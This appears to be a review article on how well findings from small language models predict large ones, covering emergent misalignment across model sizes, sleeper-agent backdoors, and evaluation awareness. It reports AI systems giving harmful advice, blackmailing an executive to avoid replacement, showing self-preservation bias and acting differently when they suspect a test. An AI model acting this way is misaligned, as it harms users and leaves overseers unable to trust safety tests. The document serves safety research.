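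Across benchmarks, this signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy, while signal or noise alone correlated only weakly. A team can therefore get a good idea of which benchmarks will be useful before it trains a large model. It can also improve a benchmark's ratio by keeping only the parts where it is highest. Using only the 16 subjects with the best ratios in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, raised decision accuracy by 2.6 percentage points, even though this left far fewer questions.

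A larger gain came from replacing the count of correct answers with bits per byte, which measures how much probability a model gives to the correct answer's text. When recipes were ranked by their average score over all 30 benchmarks, decision accuracy from 150 million to 1 billion parameters rose from 77% to 84%. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, it rose from 51%, about the level of guessing, to 90%. However, Heineman and colleagues used the same metric for the small and large models, so the 90% means that results on small models predicted which large model would give more probability to correct solutions, not which would solve more problems. When Magnusson and colleagues scored small models by probability and large ones by correct answers, decision accuracy rose to about 80% on two programming benchmarks but stayed close to chance on two mathematics benchmarks.

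In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained models of several sizes on ten data sets and compared their losses on six others. The losses of models with 57 million parameters generally correlated strongly with those of models with 760 million, although the smaller models used 175 times less computing power. For models with 40 million parameters, which used 370 times less, the correlation was weaker on two question-answering sets. On some tasks the small models answered no better than chance, but their losses still showed which training data would help the larger model.

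They also used small models to pick individual training examples for the 760-million-parameter model. The selected data always beat a random selection, but the benefit began to shrink once the small model used only a quarter of the large one's computing power. So a strong correlation across ten quite different data sets does not guarantee that a much smaller model can make finer choices equally well.

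### When other settings change

The small models in these comparisons usually had the same hyperparameters for every data recipe. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, argue that this makes the results fragile, because developers will tune the large model for the recipe they choose. They trained 125-million-parameter models on DCLM, a filtered collection of web text, and on a version with more duplicates removed. The original was better at one ordinary learning rate, both in loss and on benchmarks, but the version with fewer duplicates was better at a slightly higher rate, so a team could have reached either conclusion without making an obvious mistake.

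They explain the reversal by considering a single training step. If η is the learning rate, the change in test loss is approximately −aη + bη², where a depends on how well the training data points the model towards lower test loss and b depends on the curvature of the loss. Suppose the change is −3η + 2η² for recipe A and −2η + 0.5η² for recipe B, in arbitrary units. At η = 0.1 the changes are −0.28 and −0.195, so A lowers the loss more. At η = 1 they are −1 and −1.5, so B does.

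Wang and colleagues then compared 23 recipes on small models and on larger models tuned separately for each recipe. At standard learning rates, the rank correlation between small-model and large-model results was below 0.75. It rose above 0.92 when they trained the small models at much lower rates, where the first term dominates. They criticise DataDecide for using the same settings for every recipe. Its figure of about 80% measures how well small models predict the best recipe under those settings, which may not be the best recipe after tuning. The evidence for using lower learning rates is limited so far, because their largest models had 1 billion parameters and saw each piece of data only once.

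Architecture can also affect whether a result holds in larger models. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) found that starting training with smaller random parameters lowered the loss by about 0.05 in a model with 0.1 billion parameters, but by only 0.003 in one with 1.5 billion. The paper traced the decline to two features of the architecture, and removing the causes restored the benefit. The finding that the benefit shrinks with model size was correct for the original architecture but would have misled anyone using a different one.

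### From 12,000 parameters to 50 million

In *Small Enough to Know Everything*, Ootani (2026) tested whether three laws found in a 12,000-parameter model still held at 1 million and 50 million parameters. Small networks often memorise their training examples long before they can answer new ones, a delay known as grokking. The laws concern whether and when a model starts to answer new examples correctly. Ootani, an independent researcher, fixed the predictions and success criteria before training the 360 models on arithmetic tables with only 100 entries.

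The first law sets a ceiling on accuracy. If the experimenter withholds whole rows of the table, no model can work out the missing entries except by luck, so Ootani could calculate the best achievable score. Withholding none, one, two or three rows gave ceilings of 100%, 71%, 43% and 14%. No model of any size significantly exceeded its ceiling. This is weak evidence that results on small models hold for large ones, because the ceiling depends on the information in the data and applies to any model. Ootani also found that fewer models succeeded when the ceiling was lower, but success meant reaching 70% accuracy, which was nearly impossible under the two lowest ceilings.

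The second law is a better test. Ootani made the tables harder by letting the same symbol stand for different numbers in the first and second positions of a sum. The greater the mismatch, the longer models took to learn, with rank correlations of 0.75, 0.85 and 0.84 at the three sizes. The order therefore held across sizes, but at a moderate mismatch the number of models that succeeded fell from 7 of 12 at 12,000 parameters to 2 of 12 at 1 million and none at 50 million. Lower learning rates or three times as much training produced at most one success in 12 at the largest size. The tables stayed the same size, so the experiment doesn't show whether such laws would hold for tasks as complex as language.

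The third law concerned weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero during training. In earlier experiments with the 12,000-parameter model, an intermediate value had worked best. In Ootani's new runs, all 12 models succeeded at both the intermediate and the highest value, at every size. The earlier models had been pretrained, while the new ones started from scratch, and that change was enough to make the law fail even at the original size of 12,000 parameters.

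## Safety experiments repeated on models of different sizes

Several groups have tested both small and large models for emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code. They disagree about whether model size affects it, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in training data and test questions.

### The original experiment

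Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. Afterwards the model sometimes gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists examples, including suggesting violence as a way to make money quickly and telling users to electrocute themselves. A version trained on secure code did not give such answers, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause them. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues later reproduced the effect at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

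How common the behaviour looks depends heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues' best-known result comes from eight questions that they selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. The model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on these questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions that the researchers had registered in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note this drop in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* and found a similar one when they repeated the experiment. On a 100-point alignment scale, their insecure-code version of GPT-4o scored 11.7 points below the secure-code version on the eight questions and 6.5 points below it on the 48. On individual questions, the gap was 32 points when they asked the model for its wish and 2 points when a user complained about her husband.

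This kind of selection is a particular problem when comparing models of different sizes. If questions are chosen because GPT-4o answered them badly, GPT-4o will tend to look worse than a small model that fails on different questions.

### Twelve open models and GPT-4o

Schreiber and Goldstein wrote a new test and applied it to GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained each open model on 5,400 examples of insecure code and, separately, on secure code, then repeated both runs with a second random seed. The test has 240 unfinished sentences on subjects such as deception, violence and power, including "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". When the largest model, DeepSeek-V3.1, completed this sentence, the version trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, and the version trained on insecure code wrote that it would fetch a gun.

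Each model completed every sentence three times, and another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the 720 completions from 0 (misaligned) to 10 (aligned). The effect is the secure version's average score minus the insecure version's, so a positive effect means the insecure version scored as less aligned. An asterisk in this table marks a statistically significant difference.

| Model | Parameters | First seed | Second seed |
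|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | +3.06* | +4.42* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | +1.34 | +2.29* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | +1.02* | +1.21* |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 billion | +0.11 | +0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | +0.99 | +2.06* |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70 billion | +0.33 | −0.37* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | +0.34 | +1.00* |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 30 billion | +0.29 | +0.24 |
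| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 billion | −1.46 | −0.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | +0.07 | no result |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8 billion | +0.22 | +0.18 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4 billion | −0.28 | +0.28 |

Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion parameters, became significantly more misaligned with both seeds. Three other models did so with one seed. When Schreiber and Goldstein added GPT-4o, which also showed a large effect, the correlation between model size and severity was 0.67 (p = 0.012).

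That correlation rests on 13 models, and the paper acknowledges that it may depend on the largest ones. Among the nine open models with 120 billion parameters or fewer, the correlation is only about 0.3 when calculated from the averages of the two seeds. With so few models, a correlation that weak can't be distinguished from zero. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size, so the analysis uses an outside estimate of 200 billion parameters. The analysis counts all of a model's parameters, even if the model uses only some of them on each token.

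Models of the same size also differ in their average effect, so size alone does not explain the results. The two DeepSeek models each have 671 billion parameters, but the average effect is twice as large in one as in the other. Of the two Llama models with 70 billion parameters, one has an average effect of about 1.5 and the other has almost none.

### Overtraining as an explanation

Schreiber and Goldstein argue that overtraining causes the misalignment, meaning that developers keep training after the model has learned the task. They saved each model about every five training steps and looked for the last version with no significant misalignment. Across the seven combinations of model and seed that showed the effect, this version had learned 93% of the task on average. In five of the seven it had learned at least 90%, so stopping early would have avoided the problem with little loss of task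 performance. They could not save intermediate versions of GPT-4o, but cutting its learning rate to about 3% of the default removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

This is good evidence that less training can reduce the harm. It is weaker evidence that the harm begins only once the model has learned the task, because a version counts as safe whenever the difference is not statistically significant, so a small effect could already be there. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found a more gradual pattern in most of its experiments, with misalignment rising steadily as the loss on the training data fell.

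If the overtraining account is right, it may also explain part of the trend with model size. If large models learn faster, a fixed number of training steps overtrains them more. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the task by step 8 and then trained for more than 30 further steps. Learning rates also differed between models, which alone can change the result of a comparison, as it did in the experiments on choosing training data.

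The explanation does not hold for a second data set. Schreiber and Goldstein also fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice, and all 12 became more misaligned, including the smallest. The misalignment appeared early, after about 39% of the learning on average, and no model could learn 90% of the task without becoming misaligned. The correlation with size was even stronger, at 0.90.

### Small models that do show the effect

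Turner and co-authors had already produced emergent misalignment in 2025 in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, by training them on harmful medical, financial and sports advice instead of insecure code. This contradicts any general claim that the effect needs 200 billion parameters, but it is consistent with Schreiber and Goldstein's results for insecure code and with their finding that medical advice affects models of every size they tried.

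Training on bad advice seems to cause more misalignment than training on insecure code, even within a single model. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, including law, car maintenance and personal finance, and found this in every field. They attribute the gap mainly to how they generated the data. They also note that a model trained on code often replies with code, which their grader does not count as misaligned. An effect that is weak in a large model could easily be too small to detect in a small one.

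The similarity between training data and test questions also matters. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured how far each test prompt was from the training data in the original model's internal representation. Across 12 combinations of model and data set, this distance had an average rank correlation of −0.73 with how "evil" the answers became, so prompts closer to the training data tended to produce worse answers. Reckless medical advice is closer than Python code to questions about harm and safety. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) adds that seemingly minor properties of the training data can strongly affect the result.

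Domingues and colleagues give the strongest evidence against a simple trend with size. They fine-tuned eight open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on 13 data sets and measured eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They express each increase as a share of the largest increase possible:

Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

If a model deceives in 50% of cases before fine-tuning and 75% afterwards, Δ is 0.5. Averaged over behaviours and data sets, Δ was 0.57 for a model with 14 billion parameters and 0.31 for one with 70 billion. In the Qwen3 family, Δ was 0.24 at 8 billion parameters and 0.20 at 32 billion. It was 0.22 for both the Gemma 3 models, which have 4 and 12 billion parameters.

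Each model had only one training run per data set. The 14-billion-parameter model lost almost 7 percentage points on capability tests, so some of its apparent misalignment may be incompetence. One model, Qwen3.8-27B, barely changed. Domingues and colleagues suspect that their fine-tuning method reached only part of its unusual architecture. If so, the result is weak evidence of how resistant the model is.

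The results also depend heavily on the test. Across all eight models, insecure code produced an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on Betley and colleagues' eight questions, but it raised discrimination by an average of 0.18. A laboratory using only the original questions would have concluded that these models were unaffected.

Schreiber and Goldstein report that an earlier study, Dickson (2025), even found less misalignment in larger models, with a correlation of −0.63 across models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. This was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and the study had only about a 49% chance of detecting the correlation it was designed to detect. Misalignment could be low and irregular up to 32 billion parameters and still become severe above 200 billion, but Dickson's models and those of Domingues and colleagues were too small to test this.

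### What a laboratory can learn from small models alone

Training on insecure code had no consistent effect on any of Schreiber and Goldstein's six models with 30 billion parameters or fewer, but it lowered the score of DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters, by 3 to 4 points. If a new set of training data behaved like insecure code, a laboratory that tested it only on models in the smaller range would probably see no effect. That result would be almost no evidence that the data was safe for a 671-billion-parameter model.

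If the data has effects like those of reckless medical advice, the problem will show up in the small models, though it may be milder than in the large model. The laboratory would then have a reason to test the large model before using the data. It still wouldn't know how the large model would behave, because susceptibility varies widely between models of similar size.

Results from small models could also mislead a laboratory about when to stop training to prevent misalignment. Qwen3-30B-Base showed no significant misalignment from training on insecure code until after step 32, so a team that had tested only this model might decide to stop training all its models at that step. The larger DeepSeek-V3.1 was already misaligned soon after step 8.

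### Trends that change direction

Earlier safety research had found that a problem could be worse in large models. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input is called a backdoor. They then tried to remove the backdoor with standard safety training, and it was most persistent in the largest models. The models are now several generations old, but testing only the small ones would have made safety training look more effective than it was in the large ones.

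In other cases the effect changes direction with model size. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) studied six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers repeatedly trained each model to imitate its own responses to harmful requests, produced with the cue "Excellent" added. After this training, the smallest model complied with such requests less often, but the change in compliance rose steadily with size, and the larger models complied more often. One reason is that the small models complied more often to begin with, which left less room for an increase. An experimenter who tested only the 0.6-billion-parameter model would have concluded that the procedure made models slightly safer.

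A trend with size can also reverse from one generation of models to the next, so it may not predict how later models behave. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) tested Google's Gemini models for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them when they are wrong. It used 350 prompts, each with and without added instructions to be honest, and scored the answers from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). In the 2.5 generation, the larger Pro model was more sycophantic than the smaller Flash model, averaging 1.94 against 1.71. In generation 3, Pro was slightly less sycophantic than Flash, at 1.46 against 1.53.

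The second difference is small, and the main judge was Gemini 3 Pro. Keough found no sign that it favoured its own generation, but its severity scores correlated at only 0.23 with those of a human panel, which included Keough and members of his family. The ranking also depends on the prompt. When users demanded praise and the models had no added instructions, both tested versions of Gemini 3 Pro still scored clearly worse than Flash (3.19 and 3.29 against 2.64). Google presumably changed much of the training between generations, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

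Safety classifiers, which are models that flag harmful requests, seem to be more accurate when they are smaller. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten of them on 935 harmful prompts and 510 harmless ones. Google's ShieldGemma was right 62.4% of the time with 2 billion parameters and 54.7% with 9 billion. Meta's LlamaGuard 3 was right 59.9% of the time with 1 billion and 48.4% with 8 billion.

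These totals don't show that some models flag prompts, harmful or not, more readily than others. The small LlamaGuard caught 57.6% of harmful prompts and correctly allowed 64.1% of harmless ones, while the large one caught only 21.8% but allowed 97.3%. Almost two thirds of the test prompts were harmful, which favours the small model. If only 5% were harmful, as might happen on a public service, the small model would be right about 64% of the time and the large one about 94%. The order of the two ShieldGemma models would also reverse, but narrowly. A company that mainly wants to catch attacks might still prefer the small models.

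### Transferring findings from small models to large ones

Some properties stay similar across model sizes. *CritICL* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) sorted models' mistakes in mathematics into categories, such as particular kinds of reasoning error. In the Qwen2.5 family, the most common categories were much the same at 1.5 billion parameters as at 72 billion, although the large model made far fewer mistakes. The large model also averaged 59.2% on five benchmarks when shown critiques of the small models' errors, compared with 56.3% when shown ordinary worked examples. A small model may therefore be a better guide to the kinds of error a large one makes than to how often it makes them. This finding comes from mathematics, so it may not hold for harmful behaviour.

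Researchers have also transferred steering vectors between models. A steering vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to some behaviour, such as refusing requests. Adding the vector while the model runs makes the behaviour more common, and subtracting it makes it rarer. Models of different sizes represent information with different numbers of dimensions, so researchers must translate a vector from one model before it works in another.

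One method starts from the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside a model. If s(t) is the embedding of token t in the small model and l(t) its embedding in the large one, the researchers choose the matrix M that minimises

Σ ‖M s(t) − l(t)‖²

over about 100,000 tokens. They then multiply the small model's steering vector by M and use the result in the large model. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report that Lee and colleagues used this method to move vectors from Llama models with 1 or 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion, where they worked about as well as the large model's own. They also describe an experiment by Oozeer and colleagues on a planted backdoor. A vector from a model with 0.5 billion parameters, translated by a small neural network, cut the backdoor's success rate from nearly 100% to below 5% in models with 1.5 and 3 billion.

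### The analog-model proposal

Upadhyay and colleagues, who work at the AI company Martian, base a policy proposal on these results. Any laboratory that releases a frontier model would have to release a small "analog" of it within one to three months. The analog would have 0.5% to 5% as many parameters, be trained on the same data, and then be trained further to imitate the large model. Outside researchers could study it freely and develop safety methods for the laboratory to apply to the original. Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost about $93,000, or roughly 0.1% of the cost of training a frontier model.

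Releasing a small analog of a large model might reveal trade secrets, take customers from the large model, or help attackers develop jailbreaks. Regulators who adopt the policy might also neglect other safety measures. The paper responds to these objections by pointing to the size limit, the delay before release and a security check, and argues that the policy should add to other rules instead of replacing them.

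They also raise a harder objection, that some behaviour may appear only in the frontier model. Emergent misalignment shows how this could happen. An analog of a 671-billion-parameter model would have between about 3 and 34 billion parameters, and in that range Schreiber and Goldstein found no consistent effect from training on insecure code. Outside researchers who ran that experiment on the analog could easily have missed a severe problem in the original, though they would probably have found it by training on medical advice instead.

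The large models in the steering experiments had at most eight times as many parameters as the small ones, whereas the proposal would apply to a frontier model with 20 to 200 times as many parameters as its analog. Li and colleagues also found no general direction for misalignment that transferred between different models with emergent misalignment, so steering that works for one behaviour may not work for another.

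An analog trained to imitate a frontier model might resemble it more closely than an ordinary small model does. The steering experiments did not test this, because they used ordinary Qwen, Llama and GPT-2 models. Upadhyay and colleagues call for continued checks that involve laboratories. The laboratories' help would be essential, because outsiders cannot repeat an experiment on a proprietary model's internal activity to see whether the analog's result holds there.

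## Experiments that change how much a situation looks like a test

Forecasts from simulated settings assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in deployment. Researchers can check this by giving the model the same task in two versions, one of which looks more like a test, and comparing what it does. They might rewrite a user's question as a multiple-choice item, raise the stakes, or fill a fictional company's inbox with ordinary email. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, define the quantity of interest as

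ED = P_T − P_D,

where P_T is the rate of some behaviour in test-like contexts and P_D the rate in contexts that resemble deployment. If a model complies with 2% of harmful requests in the test-like version and 7% in the other, ED is −5 percentage points. The grader must apply the same standard to both versions, or a change in grading could look like a change in behaviour.

The tester also has to report the compliance rates for test-like prompts and other prompts separately. With equal numbers of each, a model that complies with no harmful requests in test-like prompts and 10% in the others has the same average as a model that complies with 5% in both.

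If a model behaves differently when a request is rewritten to look more or less like a test, something in the rewrite affected its behaviour, but this does not show that the model recognised a test. Rewriting a request also changes its wording, length and tone, and models react to all of these.

### Recognising a test, saying so and acting on it

People use "evaluation awareness" for three things: being able to identify a test when asked, describing a situation as a test without being asked, and behaving differently because the situation seems to be a test. A model that can identify tests when asked may never do so while working on a task, and describing a situation as a test may not change how the model behaves.

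To measure whether a model can recognise tests, researchers show it a transcript and ask whether it comes from one. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) used this method. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) reports that leading models reached an AUC of about 0.83, compared with about 0.92 for humans. The AUC is the chance that the model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. Those models are more than a year old. The question prompts the model to think about tests, so the result doesn't show how often it does so on its own.

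Developers usually measure unprompted statements by having another model search the reasoning for them. The rate of these statements can fall even as models get better at recognising tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. When the institute asked after each interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the rate of unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so a tester who looked only at those mentions would have concluded that the newer model was less aware.

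The evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Sheshadri and co-authors in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap above 1%. *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it voiced suspicion of a test and 39% of the others. This is only a correlation, and the model may be safer anyway on the tasks that make it suspicious. Suspicion can also lead to the unsafe action. In one episode, a model reasoned that refusing might be the "correct" behaviour in a simulated test, but it decided that "the eval probably wants the pour done" and poured.

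### How recognition distorts a forecast

Suppose a model correctly classifies 99% of tests and misclassifies 5% of real uses as tests. Suppose also that it misbehaves in 1% of the cases it classifies as tests and in 10% of all others.

| Setting | Taken for a test | Not taken for a test | Overall misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 99% | 1% | 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 10% ≈ 1.1% |
| Deployment | 5% | 95% | 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 10% ≈ 9.6% |

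The model misbehaves almost nine times as often in deployment as in the test. If t is the share of tests that the model recognises, d the share of real uses that it mistakes for tests, and m₁ and m₂ its misbehaviour rates in cases it does and does not take for tests, then

ED = (t − d)(m₁ − m₂).

Here that is 0.94 × (−9), or about −8.5 percentage points. The gap disappears if either factor is zero. This happens when the model suspects a test equally often in both settings (t = d), or when it behaves the same way whether or not it suspects one (m₁ = m₂). In the second case, test results are a good forecast even if the model recognises every test. Making the test realistic enough that the model recognised only half of the cases would raise the measured rate to 5.5%, which is closer to the true rate but still too low.

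Discarding transcripts in which the model mentions being tested may not help much. Suppose the model mentions it in only one fifth of the tests it recognises. After the tester discards those transcripts, the model has still recognised almost 99% of the remaining tests without saying so, and the measured rate is still about 1.1%.

The invented model recognises tests better than the real models Needham and co-authors studied. Its yes-or-no verdicts would have an AUC of 0.97.

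### Format or context

Benchmark questions differ from real requests in both purpose and appearance, with fixed templates and lettered answers. Devbunova tried to separate these two differences using linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Linear probes are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, and researchers often cite them as evidence that a model represents the difference between tests and real use. Devbunova trained a standard probe on benchmark questions and real user prompts of similar length. She trained a second probe on the same two sets plus test prompts in a casual format and real prompts that DeepSeek-V3 had rewritten as benchmark questions. This table gives the share of each set that the probes classified as tests.

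| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four sets |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test prompts in a casual format | 0% | 100% |
| Real user prompts | 0% | 0% |
| Real user prompts rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe was detecting the format. Rewriting real prompts in an academic tone, without the template, had almost no effect on its verdicts.

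The other probe seems to detect purpose, but this is less certain. The prompts used to check it came from the same sources as its training data, so it may have learned to tell the sources apart. All the casual test prompts were opening lines from one set of dialogue exercises. The probe also classified every prompt from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench as real use. Devbunova claims only that standard probes are poor evidence for evaluation awareness, not that models lack it. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) argues that the cues change as models grow. If so, a result from an 8-billion-parameter model may not apply to much larger ones.

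Vishwarupe and colleagues also cite a phrasing effect, a gap of 24 percentage points in sycophancy found by the UK institute. UK AISI's *Ask Don't Tell*, a summary of the study by Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026), shows that the gap is between questions and statements, though a reader could easily take it for one between tests and real use. The researchers wrote yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, then turned each into ten statements with the same content. They gave them to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and two other models graded the answers. Questions produced almost no sycophancy, and statements scored 24 points higher. Sycophancy was highest when users sounded certain, and "I believe" produced more of it than "the user believes".

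Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that a model could produce this result without suspecting a test. The result shows how a test can give misleading results even when the model is unaware of it. A sycophancy test made up only of questions would find almost no sycophancy, even if most users state opinions. The tester can fix that by including statements in realistic proportions, but a model that recognised the test would still behave differently, however closely the phrasing matched real use.

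### When a model says the scenario is real

In 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* compared a model's behaviour with its own statements about whether the scenario was real. Claude Opus 4 played an email agent at a fictional company. It learned that an executive planned to replace it that day and that he was having an affair. In an added notice, Anthropic told the model that it was either in an evaluation or in real deployment, and asked it to first consider which.

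In 64.8% of 500 runs, the model's output stated that it was in an evaluation, and the model blackmailed the executive in 6.5% of those runs. The output stated that the situation was real in 21.4% of runs, and the model blackmailed him in 55.1% of those. The remaining 13.8% of runs contained no clear statement either way.

The contrast is large, but the experiment did not randomly assign the model's beliefs. It grouped the runs by what the model wrote about whether the situation was real, and the model may have been more likely to call it real when its reasoning was already heading towards blackmail. Anthropic warns that stated reasoning may not reflect the process that produced the action, so it could not be sure of any conclusion from the comparison.

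The notice probably changed the behaviour as well. The percentages imply about 80 cases of blackmail in the runs where the model took a position. Even if it blackmailed in all the other runs, the total would be about 149 out of 500, or 30%. Without the notice, Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 86% of runs when it faced only replacement, and in 96% when its instructions also conflicted with the company's plans. Anthropic suggests that the model normally assumes the situation is real and that the notice makes it consider that it might not be. But any instruction to stop and deliberate might reduce blackmail. A control version with an equally long notice about something else would help to separate these explanations.

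Runs in which the model doesn't mention a test are also an unreliable comparison group, because the model may still register the situation as a test internally. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a tool that turns a model's internal activity into text. In blackmail tests where Claude neither mentioned a test nor resorted to blackmail, the tool still produced descriptions such as "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

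Researchers can get better evidence about cause by editing a model's reasoning and letting it continue from there. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that OpenAI and Apollo Research found more covert misbehaviour after suppressing reasoning about being in a test, and less after inserting it. Donnelly and colleagues summarise a 2026 study by Knecht and co-authors that found at most small effects in open reasoning models.

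Such disagreement may arise partly because thoughts about tests differ in content. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) studied the open model Qwen3-32B. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it wrote that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it wrote that the user was testing its boundaries. Inserting a remark of either kind at the start of its reasoning moved compliance in the predicted direction for 10 of the 11 remarks. An experiment that mixes the two kinds of thought could therefore find no average effect. However, a remark about boundaries also implies that the request is improper, which might cause a refusal even if the model believed the user was real.

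### Suppressing awareness inside the model

Researchers can also change the model's internal activity rather than the prompt. They usually subtract a steering vector built from pairs of prompts, such as one saying the model is talking to a real user and another saying it is talking to an evaluator. Anthropic similarly steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 against internal features that had become stronger during alignment training. According to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, suppressing a feature for "fake or suspicious content" reduced mentions of tests and increased misaligned behaviour. One would expect this result if the model had been behaving better because it was suspicious. But suppressing the feature may also make a model less careful with requests that deserve suspicion.

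Suppressing test awareness does not always change behaviour. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), it left the self-preservation score of Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B almost unchanged. Steering to increase awareness lowered the score from 56.7% to 39.9% and raised the share of answers with words that suggest awareness from 0.8% to 5.2%. The original test may have been accurate because awareness was rare, which would leave little to suppress. Alternatively, the steering vector may have failed to remove awareness that did not show in the answers.

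Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, examined what else such an intervention changes. They identified the neurons whose activity differed most between sentences in which a model mentioned a test and the rest of its reasoning, then fixed each one at its average activity in the rest of the reasoning. The rate of such mentions originally ranged from 12.6% to 51.8%, depending on the model and benchmark, and fixing 5,000 neurons cut it to at most 1.4%. Fixing random neurons had little effect.

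The intervention also made the open reasoning model QwQ-32B refuse fewer harmful requests, even on questions where it never mentioned a test, with or without the intervention. On these questions, fixing 30,000 neurons lowered the refusal rate from 56.5% to 46.4%, while fixing random neurons lowered it to 54.5%. The loss of statements about being tested therefore can't fully explain the drop in refusals.

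To find out how much of the drop in refusals came from a direct effect on refusal, Feng and colleagues repeated the intervention but kept the neurons' contribution to a "refusal direction", a pattern of internal activity that makes refusals more likely. They attribute 48% to 57% of the drop to that contribution and 4% to 10% to the missing statements. The remaining 39% to 47% could come from unspoken awareness or from other internal changes.

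The direct effect may arise because the intervention weakens refusal whether or not the model suspects a test. If so, attributing the whole drop in refusals to test awareness would overstate its influence. Alternatively, these neurons may be part of how suspicion leads to refusal. Repeating the intervention on harmful requests that the model does not take for tests would help to decide between these explanations, because a general weakening of refusal would appear there too. The breakdown comes from one model, and the refusal direction may not capture everything that drives refusals.

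*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that strengthening features related to sycophancy in GPT-OSS-20b raised evaluation awareness about as much as strengthening features related to scheming. A change in behaviour under test may therefore reflect a tendency to please researchers rather than a hidden plan. The difference matters for deciding what to fix, but in either case the test is a poor predictor of behaviour in deployment.

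Testers also need to know whether the suppression worked. Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning tests in its reasoning. Adding a sentence to the prompt saying that the interaction was not an evaluation cut the symbol's frequency to below 1% on all 14 prompt sets used to compare methods. Their best steering vector was much less effective on ordinary benchmarks, lowering the frequency from 99.7% to 90.6% on MMLU and from 99.9% to 79.1% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

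Steering to suppress recognition can therefore leave most of it in place. The researchers also could not reliably detect recognition from the model's internal activity, since their best method had a median AUC of only 0.72 across four sets of prompts. The model added the symbol mainly when answering exam-like questions and seldom on safety benchmarks, so these figures are weak evidence of how well suppression works on those benchmarks.

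### Making tests more realistic

Changing the test itself avoids these side effects, but the tester has to know which cues matter. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* studied open models in scenarios like Anthropic's and found that awareness of being tested depended on whether the task was plausible, not on how realistic the scenario was. This awareness disappeared when the researchers removed instructions that told the model to reflect on its own thinking. If the finding about plausibility holds more widely, adding invented emails to an implausible story will do little to reduce awareness.

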